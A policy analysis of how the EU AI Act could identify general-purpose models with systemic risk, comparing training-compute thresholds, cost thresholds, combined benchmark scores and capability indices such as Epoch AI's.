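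Synthetic data, meaning training examples that another model has written, also makes training compute harder to count. In one study that Erben and colleagues cite, fine-tuning on high-quality synthetic data raised a small model's score on a maths benchmark from 45 to 68 percent, using about 2 percent of the original training compute. Small models still seem to lack the broad reasoning of larger ones, so the gain partly reflects narrow skills. Producing the data can take much more compute than training on it, particularly if a model writes 100 answers to a question and the developer keeps one.

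Erben and colleagues would not count the compute used to generate synthetic data that other developers could reuse, although they note that recital 111 lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count. They would count it when the data are useful only to the model in training. AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, used about 500 times as much compute to choose each move as to learn from it. Their rule would count all of that compute. The distinction is workable, but it gives developers a reason to move effort from training into making reusable data.

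Reinforcement learning after the main training run has done the most to weaken the link between training compute and capability. In this kind of training, a model attempts problems and receives a reward when it succeeds. The operations count towards the threshold, but they can add far more ability than the same number used to train on more text. Erben and colleagues estimate that one fine-tuning stage of Llama 3.1 405B used about 1 percent as much compute as its initial training. DeepSeek spent about 20 percent of the budget for R1, its reasoning model, on training after the initial run.

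OpenAI went further with GPT-5, which used less training compute than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* attributes the drop to OpenAI's decision to concentrate on this later stage. The older and larger GPT-4.5 had already disappointed. In *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Epoch AI analyst Josh You told the news site Transformer that he believed OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller Claude model from Anthropic.

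DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's reasoning model o1 seem roughly similar in ability, but they probably fall on opposite sides of the AI Act's presumption, which starts at 10^25 FLOP. DeepSeek built R1 on DeepSeek-V3, and if later training took 20 percent of the total compute, the whole model took about 4.1 × 10^24 FLOP, less than half the threshold. Epoch AI thinks o1 probably took more than 10^25, yet Ho notes that DeepSeek seemed to catch up with it within months. Inflection-2, a model from 2023, is at the threshold, with 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP.

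### Compute spent after training

A model can also do better by working longer on each question, for example by reasoning step by step or by producing many answers and choosing the best. This uses inference compute, the computation done when someone uses a trained model, which isn't counted in training compute. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, reasoning models were as big an improvement on some benchmarks as the Transformer had been.

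Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, suggests that an ability that needs 10^26 FLOP of training when a model answers in one pass might need only 10^24 with enough inference compute. These figures are illustrative, not measured. Ansari also calls the claim that training compute determines capability "empirically false at the frontier". This is right if "determines" means that nothing else matters. But that doesn't make the two unrelated, since longer reasoning helps a strong model more than one that lacks the basic knowledge.

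Model developers sometimes run inference themselves. OpenAI built o1 to reason at length and runs it for customers, so it is both the provider and the downstream user. Erben and colleagues are therefore too quick to place inference outside a threshold aimed at developers on the grounds that it happens downstream.

It is hard, however, to decide which compute a combined threshold should count. The total compute used to run a model for all its users mostly measures its popularity. The compute used for a single answer is a better measure of capability, but whoever runs the model can raise it at any time, even after the Commission has classified the model. A regulator could test every model with a large amount of inference compute, but that would be a capability test and would not give early notice.

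Ansari would keep the training compute threshold as an early screen and govern the use of models separately. Ansari assesses 20 mechanisms for monitoring, verifying or restricting use, and the technology needed for 15 of them is already in commercial operation. None is adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself. Controls at cloud companies also don't affect models that people have downloaded and run on their own machines.

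### Hooker's objections and the replies

Hooker concludes that compute thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Erben and colleagues answer five of Hooker's objections, with mixed success.

The most damaging objection is that small models increasingly beat large ones. Hooker's examples include Llama 3 8B, which easily outperforms Falcon 180B. Falcon has more than twenty times as many parameters, but the gap in compute is smaller because Meta trained Llama on much more text. By the formula above, Falcon took about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP and Llama about 7.2 × 10^23, a fivefold difference. The weaker model still used more compute, and Erben and colleagues accept that there will be more such cases. They reply that the Commission can designate a capable model below the threshold. This reply gives good support to the Act as a whole, but it is a poor defence of compute because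 the Commission would need some other measure of capability to find those models.

Hooker also complains that no legislator has explained why the threshold is 10^25. Erben and colleagues agree that the reasons should be public, and they propose choosing the threshold so that it captures a set number of leading models. Others can at least inspect this rule, but it doesn't support the current figure. When Erben and colleagues apply it, they arrive at 10^26.

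Their best replies are about measurement. Hooker asked how developers should count a mixture of experts, a model that several companies trained in stages, or arithmetic at lower numerical precision. Erben and colleagues give usable rules for most of these, and the remaining error is small next to the tenfold steps in which legislators set thresholds. Two of the rules leave gaps:

- If a developer combines ten models of 10^25 FLOP each into one mixture of experts, they would by default count the largest of the ten and not the sum. They admit that a developer could exploit this.
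- For BitNet, a design with very simple arithmetic, they suggest that the multiplier in the formula could fall from 6 to as little as 0.16. They derive this from energy savings, which are not the same as a smaller number of operations. A developer could then do almost 40 times as much training before reaching the line.

Erben and colleagues give their weakest answer to Hooker's point that training compute ignores data quality and clever optimisation. They say that the threshold can move to reflect such improvements, but a single number cannot correct for differences between developers at the same moment. If the Commission lowered the threshold far enough to cover DeepSeek-R1, it would also cover many older and weaker models, which Erben and colleagues want to avoid.

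The two sides take similar positions on the complaint that fixed numbers go out of date. Erben and colleagues propose continuous review by an expert body. Hooker would focus on the top 5 to 10 percent of models, ranked on an index that includes compute as only one component, much as the EU defines the risk of poverty relative to median income. Either method would work better than a fixed number, as long as someone carries it out.

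The five replies do not cover Hooker's objection about multilingual models, which need more compute to reach the same level in each language. This objection matters particularly in Europe because the EU has 24 official languages, and a single compute threshold is hardest on developers who try to serve all of them.

Hooker wrote in 2024 that the EU threshold would affect only a handful of models, and that thresholds were therefore mostly about imagined future systems. This part of the essay is now out of date.

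### Picking out the leaders

Erben and colleagues would use compute to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models at any given time, rather than to mark a fixed level of ability. Compute doesn't have to be as good a proxy for this. If better methods spread among all the leading developers, a given amount of compute produces more ability every year, but the models trained with the most compute are still likely to be among the best. This approach also fits the Act's definition, which compares each model with the most advanced ones.

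The threshold would then have to keep rising. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, finds that training compute for leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a threshold set at a fixed fraction of the leading models' compute would have to rise tenfold about every 17 months. Erben and colleagues consider tying it automatically to the largest known training run, for example at one tenth of it. Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which would put the threshold at about 5 × 10^25. An automatic rule would not need a new decision for each increase, but developers could not plan around it, and a leading company might time its announcements to move the threshold.

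Erben and colleagues lean towards a permanent expert body that watches the market and holds formal reviews twice a year. Each review would cover how many models the threshold catches, how capable recent models are and how fast efficiency is improving. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, while growing public resilience and the regulator's limited staff are reasons to raise it. Erben and colleagues would lower it only as a last resort and would leave other rules to deal with abilities that have spread to smaller models.

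Their immediate advice, in 2025, was to move to 10^26. The counts support a higher line but suggest that this one would not last:

- Above 10^25 FLOP, Epoch AI lists 33 models and another 22 that it cannot rule out. Its newest entries date from mid-2025, so the true number must now be considerably higher. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028.
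- Above 10^26 FLOP, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The first was Grok-3, in February 2025.

If the projection for 2027 is roughly right, a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would cover more than 20 models by then. These totals also include models that newer ones have surpassed, such as GPT-4 in the list for 10^25 FLOP. A regulator that wants to cover only the current leaders would therefore need both a higher threshold and a way to exempt old models.

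The plan fails if the best models are no longer among the largest. Erben and colleagues say that compute thresholds would stop working if developers kept reusing the same base models and improved them through later training that takes little compute, but they saw no sign of this. GPT-5, released the same year, was at least a step in that direction, though it isn't decisive evidence. A model can use less compute than GPT-4.5 (6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, according to Epoch AI) and still be in the top 20, and Epoch AI expected OpenAI to return to larger training runs with GPT-6. DeepSeek-R1 is stronger evidence, because at 4.1 × 10^24 FLOP it would fall below every cut-off that Erben and colleagues discuss.

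### Adjusted compute and training cost

One possible fix is to count "effective compute", which multiplies the training compute by an estimate of how efficiently the developer used it. If DeepSeek's methods were four times as efficient as the standard of the day, DeepSeek-V3's 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP would count as 1.3 × 10^25 and exceed the threshold. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation*, call this a highly promising metric. But the multiplier is hard to find. Researchers estimate efficiency by comparing what models can do with the compute used to train them, so the regulator would first have to choose a measure of capability. Nobody could know a model's effective compute with any confidence before training, either.

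Training cost is a simpler substitute. Erben and colleagues estimate that training with 10^25 FLOP costs roughly $7 million, whereas the Commission has spoken of tens of millions of euros. The gap may arise because there is no agreed list of which costs to count. One company may include salaries and failed experiments, and another only chip rental. Converting costs back into compute is also difficult. When Anthropic indicated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, Epoch AI could only conclude that training took between 1.1 × 10^25 and 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP.

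A threshold set in dollars would adjust partly on its own. As chips improve, the same money buys more operations, so the equivalent compute threshold would rise without any decision by the Commission. But Epoch AI finds that chip performance per dollar has grown by only 49 percent a year since 2023, far less than the fivefold annual growth in training compute. The cost of training a leading model therefore grows about 3.5-fold a year, and the Commission would have to raise a cost threshold at the same pace to keep covering the same group of models. Erben and colleagues think a cost threshold is feasible but see little to gain from it.

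## Can benchmark scores be combined into one measure of capability?

Compute and cost measure what a developer puts into a model, but Article 51 also lets the Commission use benchmarks to assess what the model can do. A single benchmark covers only one kind of task, while the Act's definition concerns a model's abilities in general. *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) describes a way to combine several scores into one number and set a threshold for it. Like Erben and colleagues' work on compute, it is one of six outside studies written for the Joint Research Centre. The Joint Research Centre (2025) expects the series to inform work under the AI Act, though the study does not represent the Commission's position.

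A regulator runs many models on the same few tests, puts the scores on a common scale and finds the combination of scores that best separates the models. A new model counts as having high-impact capabilities if its combined score reaches that of a chosen reference model. Hobbhahn and colleagues, who describe this method, leave the choice of reference model to the authorities and take no position on whether the method is a suitable "technical tool" under Article 51.

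### Choosing the tests

To qualify for the basket, a benchmark must be generally accepted by researchers and developers, and it must measure either general ability or a skill that the other benchmarks don't cover. It must be public so that providers can test their own models. Running it shouldn't cost more than about $1,000 or take one skilled person more than three days. It also must not be saturated, which Hobbhahn and colleagues define as the three best models scoring within one percentage point of the maximum.

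They propose six benchmarks:

- MMLU-Pro: multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects, with ten options each.
- GPQA Diamond: 198 graduate-level science questions that experts can answer and most non-experts cannot, even with a search engine.
- MATH Level 5: competition problems. According to Epoch AI's *MATH Level 5*, these are the 1,324 hardest questions in the test set of a larger collection.
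- HumanEval: short programming exercises.
- SWE-bench Verified: faults in real software that the model has to repair. To save money, they would use 50 of its 500 tasks.
- MLE-bench: machine-learning engineering tasks, in a reduced "lite" version.

Their worked example covers 33 models, using scores from February 2025. It leaves out SWE-bench Verified and MLE-bench, the only two of their benchmarks that test models as agents. To keep results comparable, they specify how to run each test. The model reasons step by step without seeing sample answers, and the tester runs MMLU-Pro once and averages three runs of each of the other tests.

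### From four scores to one

Scores from different benchmarks cannot be combined directly, because 80 percent is an ordinary result on HumanEval but an outstanding one on GPQA Diamond. Hobbhahn and colleagues therefore standardise the scores by subtracting the average on each benchmark and dividing by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the models' scores spread around that average. On HumanEval, the 33 models average about 73 percent, with a standard deviation of about 23 points. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 90.2 percent, so its standardised score is about 0.75, or three quarters of a standard deviation above average.

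The next step is principal component analysis. Two benchmarks can be plotted on a chart, with one on each axis and a dot for each model. Models that do well on one test usually do well on the other, so the dots form a long, narrow cloud that slopes upwards. The first principal component is the line along the length of the cloud, the direction in which the models differ most. A model's position along that line is its combined score. With four benchmarks the chart would have four dimensions, but the calculation is the same.

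Statisticians measure how much information that position retains by the share of variance, meaning the share of all the differences between models that lie along the line. The first component would capture about 25 percent if the four benchmarks were unrelated, and 100 percent if they all ranked and spaced the models identically. Hobbhahn and colleagues found that it captured 69 percent. The second component, which is the direction at right angles to the first along which the models differ most, captured 18 percent, and the third captured 6 percent. The researchers interpret the first component as general capability and discard the rest.

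For GPT-4o, the standardised scores are roughly 0.79 on MMLU-Pro, 0.30 on GPQA Diamond, 0.14 on MATH Level 5 and 0.75 on HumanEval. The analysis multiplies each score by about one half and adds the results to get a combined score of 0.99. An average model would score zero.

### The formula and the line

A provider doesn't need to repeat any of this. Once the averages, the standard deviations and the direction of the line are fixed, they collapse into one formula. If M, G, L and H are a model's scores on MMLU-Pro, GPQA Diamond, MATH Level 5 and HumanEval, each as a fraction between 0 and 1, then

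score = 2.60M + 3.27G + 2.30L + 1.98H − 5.25

For illustration, Hobbhahn and colleagues put the line at GPT-4o. Mistral Large, in its November 2024 version, lands just below it.

| Benchmark | Weight | GPT-4o | Weighted | Mistral Large | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 2.60 | 73.5% | 1.911 | 69.7% | 1.812 |
| GPQA Diamond | 3.27 | 43.9% | 1.436 | 41.9% | 1.370 |
| MATH Level 5 | 2.30 | 47.6% | 1.095 | 55.6% | 1.279 |
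| HumanEval | 1.98 | 90.2% | 1.786 | 86.6% | 1.715 |
| Total, minus 5.25 | | | 0.98 | | 0.93 |

The scores are 0.993 and 0.942 with unrounded weights. Mistral Large is clearly better at mathematics and slightly worse at everything else. It would have crossed the threshold with three or four more correct answers on GPQA Diamond.

Hobbhahn and colleagues find that the four benchmarks contribute almost equally (26, 25, 25 and 23 percent) after adjusting for how spread out the scores are on each. GPQA Diamond appears to count for most in the formula because its scores are less spread out than those on the other tests, so a gap of one percentage point there means more.

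The formula is therefore very close to a plain average. The simple mean of the four raw scores puts the top 20 models in the same order, with the same nine at or above GPT-4o. Hobbhahn and colleagues noticed the resemblance and offer a simplified version, in which each benchmark is scaled from 0 to 1 and either counts equally or has a weight that the authority sets according to importance. They think this would lose very little. It looks like the better choice for a legal test, because a provider or a court can check an average by hand and nobody has to defend weights derived from principal component analysis. That analysis is still useful for checking that the tests have enough in common for averaging them to make sense.

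### Where the score and compute disagree

Three models whose training compute is known fall on opposite sides of the two thresholds.

| Model | Estimated training compute | Above 10^25 FLOP? | Combined score | At or above GPT-4o (0.993)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP | Yes | 0.523 | No |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP | No | 1.108 | Yes |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP | No | 1.827 | Yes |

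DeepSeek-V3 used less than a tenth of the compute of Llama 3.1 405B and beat it on all four benchmarks. The Act requires Meta to notify the Commission about Llama but doesn't require DeepSeek to do so for V3, even though V3 is much closer to the best models of its time. These three examples were chosen because the measures disagree about them, so they show that compute can err in both directions but not how often it does.

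Independent tests support the order of Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3. In Vals AI's *MATH 500*, which reports results on 500 problems from the same mathematics collection, Llama 3.1 405B scored 71.4 percent, two versions of GPT-4o scored 74 and 75, and DeepSeek-V3 scored 80.4. The case of Qwen2.5-72B is weaker because it is so close to the line set by GPT-4o's combined score, which changes when the tests are repeated. In Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond*, two versions of GPT-4o scored 50.3 and 53.8 percent, compared with 43.9 in the table of Hobbhahn and colleagues. With those scores, the formula gives GPT-4o between 1.20 and 1.32, which would put Qwen2.5-72B below the line unless its own score also rose on a retest.

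Differences of this size are common between the two sets of results, and neither set is consistently higher. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 53.5 percent on GPQA Diamond in Hobbhahn and colleagues' results but only 46 percent in Vals AI's. It is well ahead of GPT-4o on this test in one set and behind it in the other.

### A method made for forecasting

This way of reducing benchmarks to a few components comes from Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto's *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024). They wanted to predict what larger models could do, not to set a legal threshold. They also wanted to avoid the expense of training a series of models at different sizes, which an ordinary scaling law requires. Hundreds of public models already existed, but their developers had used different data and methods, so the same compute produced different levels of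 ability.

Their solution was to separate ability from the efficiency of the developer. Within a family of models, such as the three sizes of Llama 2, they assumed that

capability ≈ θ × log(compute) + ν

where θ and ν are constants for that family. Every model has a place on the same capability scale, and families differ only in how well they turn compute into capability. To test this, they took 77 models from 21 families and eight benchmarks. The first principal component captured nearly 80 percent of the variance and the first three about 97 percent. Within each family, the first component rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of compute.

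In a more telling test, Ruan and colleagues fitted their curves on 47 weaker models and used them to forecast the results of 30 stronger ones, on tasks where ability seems to appear suddenly. Forecasts based on the components were much more accurate than forecasts based on training compute. The researchers also registered predictions for models that didn't exist yet, and these held up when models such as Llama 3.1 405B came out. This is good evidence that, across developers, benchmark scores predict a model's other abilities better than its training compute does.

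The same equation can be used in reverse to calculate how much compute the Llama 2 family would have needed to match any given model's capability. This number is a kind of effective compute, and a regulator that wanted to keep a threshold in FLOP could use it to express a capability threshold.

Ruan and colleagues kept three components because that usually gave the best predictions. They described the second as reasoning and the third as programming. Hobbhahn and colleagues keep only the first in their proposal for the Commission, because a legal threshold needs a single number.

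### Is one number enough?

Later studies of larger and newer collections also find one dominant dimension, despite two years of rapid change in both models and tests. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that a single factor accounted for 75 percent of the variance in 156 models' scores on ten benchmarks. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) used scores from July 2026 on twelve benchmarks, four of which imitate paid professional work or work with tools. In the 96 model configurations with a full set of scores, the first component accounted for 79.4 percent of the variance.

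It is less clear what the dominant dimension represents. Kearns (2026) argues in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that the main component in such analyses is largely a proxy for model size. A method that separated size from ability better predicted results on benchmarks that were not used to fit it. In Zhu's data, which come from a period when most developers no longer publish model sizes, the main factor tracks release date, which accounts for about half of its variation.

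This is a serious complaint for a researcher who wants to know what reasoning ability is, but it matters less for the AI Act. The Act's definition depends on whether a model is among the most advanced of its day. Newer models are better, so an index that rises with release date does roughly what the definition requires. It would be a problem if the index rewarded being new or large without a matching gain in ability, and Zhu's analysis cannot show whether it does.

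A second weakness is that an average hides a model's particular strengths. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) reports an analysis by the researcher Burnham that found two main components. One was general capability, and the other, which Burnham called "Claudiness", was a profile of strong coding with weaker vision and mathematics that is typical of Anthropic's Claude models. In Hobbhahn and colleagues' table, for example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet equals OpenAI's o1-mini on HumanEval and beats it on MMLU-Pro, but its combined score is 1.78 to o1-mini's 2.53 because it is far behind in mathematics. That difference is of little use to someone worried about malicious code.

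To measure how much the other dimensions add, Zhu predicted a model's score on a professional or tool-based benchmark from its scores on the other eleven. A single index explained 77 percent of the variation, and three factors explained 81 percent. With a different family of statistical methods, which fitted the data less well, the single index did better. So one number captures most of the general differences between models, but a regulator who also cares about particular skills would have to look at the separate scores.

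Using principal component analysis to set the weights is also risky, because it gives more weight to tests whose scores correlate with those on the other tests. If a basket contained three mathematics benchmarks and one of hacking, mathematics would dominate the result, even if it had little to do with systemic risk. The near-equal weights in the worked example depend on the four tests that Hobbhahn and colleagues happened to include. They say that the basket has to be diverse and that previous studies found anywhere from one to three dominant factors.

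### How stable is the ranking?

Hobbhahn and colleagues altered their data in several ways and checked whether the order of the models changed. They compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which measures how many pairs of models keep the same order. A value of 1 means every pair is in the same order, and −1 means every pair has switched. With 33 models there are 528 pairs, so each switched pair lowers the value by a little under 0.004.

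| Change to the data | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|
| Random errors with a standard deviation of 2.5 points | 0.97 |
| Random errors of 5 points | 0.91 |
| Random errors of 10 points | 0.82 |
| One benchmark removed | 0.91 to 0.93 |
| Two benchmarks removed | 0.80 to 0.88 |
| Ten random models removed before the analysis | 0.99 |
| 30 of the 33 models removed before the analysis | 0.81 |

For errors of 10 points, they give both 0.72 and 0.82, but only 0.82 corresponds to a whole number of switched pairs. They conclude that the method is robust enough for practical purposes, but they call the tests preliminary.

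The ranking as a whole is stable, but much of that stability comes from pairs of models with very different scores. No plausible error would put Llama 2 above o3-mini, the leader of the table, and every such pair pushes the value towards 1. For legal purposes, only the models near the line matter, and there small errors decide the result. Errors of 5 points switched 23 pairs, which must mostly be models with similar scores, such as GPT-4o and Mistral Large. A more useful test would count how many models cross the line.

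A regulator could deal with this by examining more closely any model that scores within, say, 0.3 of the line, and classifying the rest by which side of the line they fall on. On the February 2025 scores, the models to examine would be GPT-4o and four others with similar scores, from Amazon's Nova Pro at 0.739 to Qwen2.5-72B at 1.108.

### DeepSeek-R1 near the bottom

Random noise also doesn't explain the worst error in the data. DeepSeek-R1 scored −2.658, which put it 31st out of 33, though it was one of the strongest models in the world at the time. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), in February 2025 it scored only 5 points below the leading American model's 1,405 on Arena, a website where people vote on which of two answers is better.

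R1 scored low because it writes out long chains of reasoning and repeatedly reached the output limit before giving an answer, which the test counted as a failure. It scored 26.5 percent on MATH Level 5 in this run, whereas Vals AI measured 92.2 percent on a broader selection of problems from the same collection. Hobbhahn and colleagues disclose the fault, warn that there may be others and describe the table as an illustration only.

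Other scores also seem wrong. QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model from Alibaba, scored under 3 percent on three tests and 80.5 percent on the fourth, which looks like the same problem. Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, supposedly got 73.3 percent on MATH Level 5, slightly more than OpenAI's o1-preview. Both Llama 2 models have 39.3 percent on GPQA Diamond, exactly the column's average, so Hobbhahn and colleagues probably filled in these missing values by statistical estimate.

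These rows affect the other models' results too, because they help set the averages and standard deviations used for every model. Four models with very low scores (the two Llama 2 models, Gemma 2 9B and DeepSeek-R1) account for about three quarters of the variance on HumanEval. These rows may also partly explain why the first component captured only 69 percent of the variance here but close to 80 percent in other studies, since a model that scores very high on one test and very low on the rest weakens the correlation between the tests.

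Some of these errors are easy to catch. GPQA Diamond has four options per question, so guessing yields about 25 percent, and R1 scored 7.1 percent. A rule requiring a rerun whenever a score falls below chance would have flagged R1, QwQ-32B-Preview and one of the Llama 3.1 models. It would not catch a strong model that loses 20 points to a poor set-up but still gets a plausible score. To catch that error, the regulator would have to compare its results with the developer's.

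### Three-step screening

Running every test on every model would waste money, particularly the agent tests, so Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest stopping early:

1. The provider runs MMLU-Pro. If the model scores below 65 percent, testing ends and nobody assumes that it has high-impact capabilities.
2. The provider runs GPQA Diamond and MATH Level 5. Testing ends if the model scores below 40 percent and 45 percent respectively.
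3. The provider runs the remaining benchmarks and calculates the combined score.

The percentages are illustrative. The MMLU-Pro threshold alone would have removed 19 of the 33 models. The wording of the second step doesn't make clear whether a model is removed for missing one threshold or only for missing both. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, missed the GPQA Diamond threshold with 35.9 percent but just passed the one for MATH Level 5 with 45.2 percent. If one miss is enough, 11 models reach the last step, compared with 13 if it takes two. The result is the same because the two extra models both end up below GPT-4o.

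The screen would have saved a lot of work without reducing accuracy, except in the case of DeepSeek-R1. That model scored 49.9 percent on MMLU-Pro, so its testing would have stopped at the first step, before anyone saw the implausible results on the other tests. Stopping early lets a single faulty run decide the outcome. A simple remedy would be to require a second run, or a check for unfinished answers, before exempting a low-scoring model from further testing.

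### Who picks the reference model?

None of the statistics determines where to draw the line. On the February 2025 scores, a line at o1-preview would have covered two models, one at DeepSeek-V3 five, one at GPT-4o nine and one at Llama 3.1 405B thirteen. Any of these groups could plausibly count as "the most advanced" models.

Hobbhahn and colleagues call GPT-4o an arbitrary place to draw the line and say that the authority should decide on legal, policy and risk grounds. For later updates, they suggest placing the line between the least capable of the "most advanced" models and the most capable of the others, which only helps an authority that already knows which models belong in which group. A gap in the scores could be a natural place for the line. There is some gap between DeepSeek-V3 (1.83) and Gemini 1.5 Pro (2.10), and between Claude 3.5 Sonnet (1.78) and Gemini 1.5 Flash (1.34), but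 other models score close to GPT-4o, both above and below it.

The compute threshold has the same problem, since nobody has explained why it is 10^25 operations. But a threshold tied to a named model is at least easier to argue about. People can try GPT-4o and judge whether it is dangerous enough to supervise, which they cannot do with a number of operations.

### The same four tests in 2026

Hobbhahn and colleagues, whose study appeared in October 2025, already thought by July that OpenAI's o1 or Claude Sonnet 4 would be a more realistic reference than GPT-4o. In the GPQA Diamond results that Vals AI updated in September 2026, 118 of the 138 entries score higher than the better GPT-4o result, and 87 score higher than o1. If either GPT-4o or o1 were the reference, the upper tier would now include most of the tested models on the market.

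Moving the line up doesn't fix this, because the tests have run out of room:

- On GPQA Diamond, the best result is 95.5 percent, from Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Vals AI has stopped running it on new models.
- On MATH 500, the best was 96.4 percent in January 2026, and Vals AI has retired that test too. On the harder Level 5 problems, o3-mini had reached 95.2 percent by February 2025.
- On HumanEval, o3-mini had 97 percent at the same date, and Hobbhahn and colleagues already suspected that the test could no longer separate the best models.
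- On MMLU-Pro, Gemini 3 Pro Preview has reached 90.1 percent. The testing company Artificial Analysis has dropped the benchmark from its index.

A perfect result on all four tests would give a combined score of 4.90. Almost two years ago, o3-mini scored 3.107, which leaves about 1.8 points to measure all the progress since then.

GPQA Diamond is not yet saturated under the rule that Hobbhahn and colleagues set, because the top three models score 95.5, 95.2 and 94.7 percent, which is not within one point of 100. But the first-place model answered only three more of the 198 questions correctly than the fifth-place model (189 against 186), and that difference is too small to base a legal classification on. The rule works here only if the regulator lowers the ceiling to allow for questions with wrong or missing answers, which Hobbhahn and colleagues permit. Stanford HAI cites a review that found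 between 2 and 42 percent of questions invalid, depending on the benchmark.

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) gives a better definition, which counts a benchmark as saturated when the top models bunch together near the highest score anyone has achieved and the differences between them are within the margin of error. The paper's saturation index runs from 0 to 1 and compares the gap between the first and fifth models with the uncertainty of the scores. For the current GPQA Diamond results the index is about 0.97, in the "very high" category, but it depends on how the uncertainty is calculated. The paper deliberately uses a reduced number of questions in that calculation, and with the full number the index would be 0.64. Of the 60 benchmarks studied, 29 were highly or very highly saturated.

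### What a new basket would need

A basket of benchmarks for 2026 would have to include tasks that take many steps, since much of what makes a model useful or dangerous is now its work as an agent. One possible model is Zhu's set of twelve benchmarks, which includes GDPval (professional tasks) and Terminal-Bench (tasks done through a computer's command line), alongside tests of science, long documents and following instructions. Epoch AI's own index uses 59 benchmarks. The two agent tests that Hobbhahn and colleagues proposed may no longer be the right ones. Stanford HAI reports that the best models rose from about 60 percent of the human level in 2024 to nearly 100 percent in 2025 on SWE-bench Verified, and Akhtar and colleagues cite evidence that some of that benchmark's automatic checks reject correct solutions.

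The tests also need to be large. Akhtar and colleagues found that benchmarks with more questions stay useful for longer, because they can detect smaller differences. That conflicts with the plan to save money by using 50 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. A model that solves half of all such tasks could easily solve anywhere from 36 to 64 percent of a sample that small. It is less clear that keeping the questions secret helps. Private benchmarks in the same data were about as saturated as public ones, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, too few to support a conclusion.

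A combined measure also requires every model to be tested on every benchmark. Of the 548 model configurations in Zhu's source, only 96 had scores on all twelve benchmarks, and the expensive benchmarks had the most missing scores. A regulator can estimate the missing scores statistically, as Hobbhahn and colleagues did, but a provider would be right to object to a binding threshold that rested on results nobody had measured. The AI Office itself would probably have to pay for the missing tests on the reference models.

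Hobbhahn and colleagues propose reviewing the benchmarks, the threshold and the testing instructions every six months, with the help of an expert group. That interval seems about right, since Stanford HAI reports that benchmarks meant to last for years are saturated within months. But each new set of benchmarks changes the scale, so a score of 0.993 on the old set has no equivalent on the new one until the regulator has tested the reference model again. A company may start developing a model under one set of benchmarks and release it under another with a different threshold, whereas it can look up the compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP on the first day.

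## Which other scales of general capability could replace it?

A fixed basket of benchmarks requires running every model on every test, and old scores lose their meaning when the tests change. Other scales of general capability avoid one or both of these problems, though nobody designed them to decide which models pose systemic risk. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index and METR's "time horizon" are research tools for tracking progress. OpenAI has proposed perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as a basis for limits that developers would adopt voluntarily. Only a framework that outside experts wrote for the Joint Research Centre is meant for the AI Act, but it is meant to decide whether a model is general-purpose at all.

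### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Schools have a similar problem when pupils sit different exams. A mark of 60 percent in a hard exam may show more ability than 80 percent in an easy one, and pupils who sat both reveal how much harder one is than the other. Item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing, makes this comparison for many pupils and exams at once. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, on which Epoch AI bases its index, applies the method to models and benchmarks. The expected score of a model on a benchmark is

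score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50 percent.

Suppose that model A scores 60 percent on an easy benchmark and model B scores 60 percent on a hard one. Neither was tested on the other benchmark, but a third model scored 90 percent on the easy one and 30 percent on the hard one. If a is 1 and the easy benchmark has a difficulty of 0, the third model's capability is 2.20 and the hard benchmark's difficulty is 3.04. A's capability is then 0.41 and B's is 3.45. The formula also predicts that A would score about 7 percent on the hard benchmark and B about 97 percent on the easy one. With real data, Epoch AI looks for the values that best fit all the known scores at once.

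The method can therefore estimate a model's capability from any subset of the benchmarks, even if the model has not been tested on the rest, as the online explainer *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* points out. A regulator could also replace a saturated benchmark with a harder one without starting a new scale, provided that some models had been tested on both.

The size of a point on the index is a convention, so it is most meaningful when compared with the pace of progress. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov cites Epoch AI's estimate that the best models gain 16.6 points a year. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the top score grew almost twice as fast over the last two years as over the two before. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra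 led the index in November 2026.

These rates would help the Commission decide how close to the best a model must come, which the AI Act does not specify. A line 10 points below the leader would cover every model that matches or beats the leaders of about seven months earlier. The Commission could defend a margin in months more easily than one in points, and the line would rise automatically as the leading models improve.

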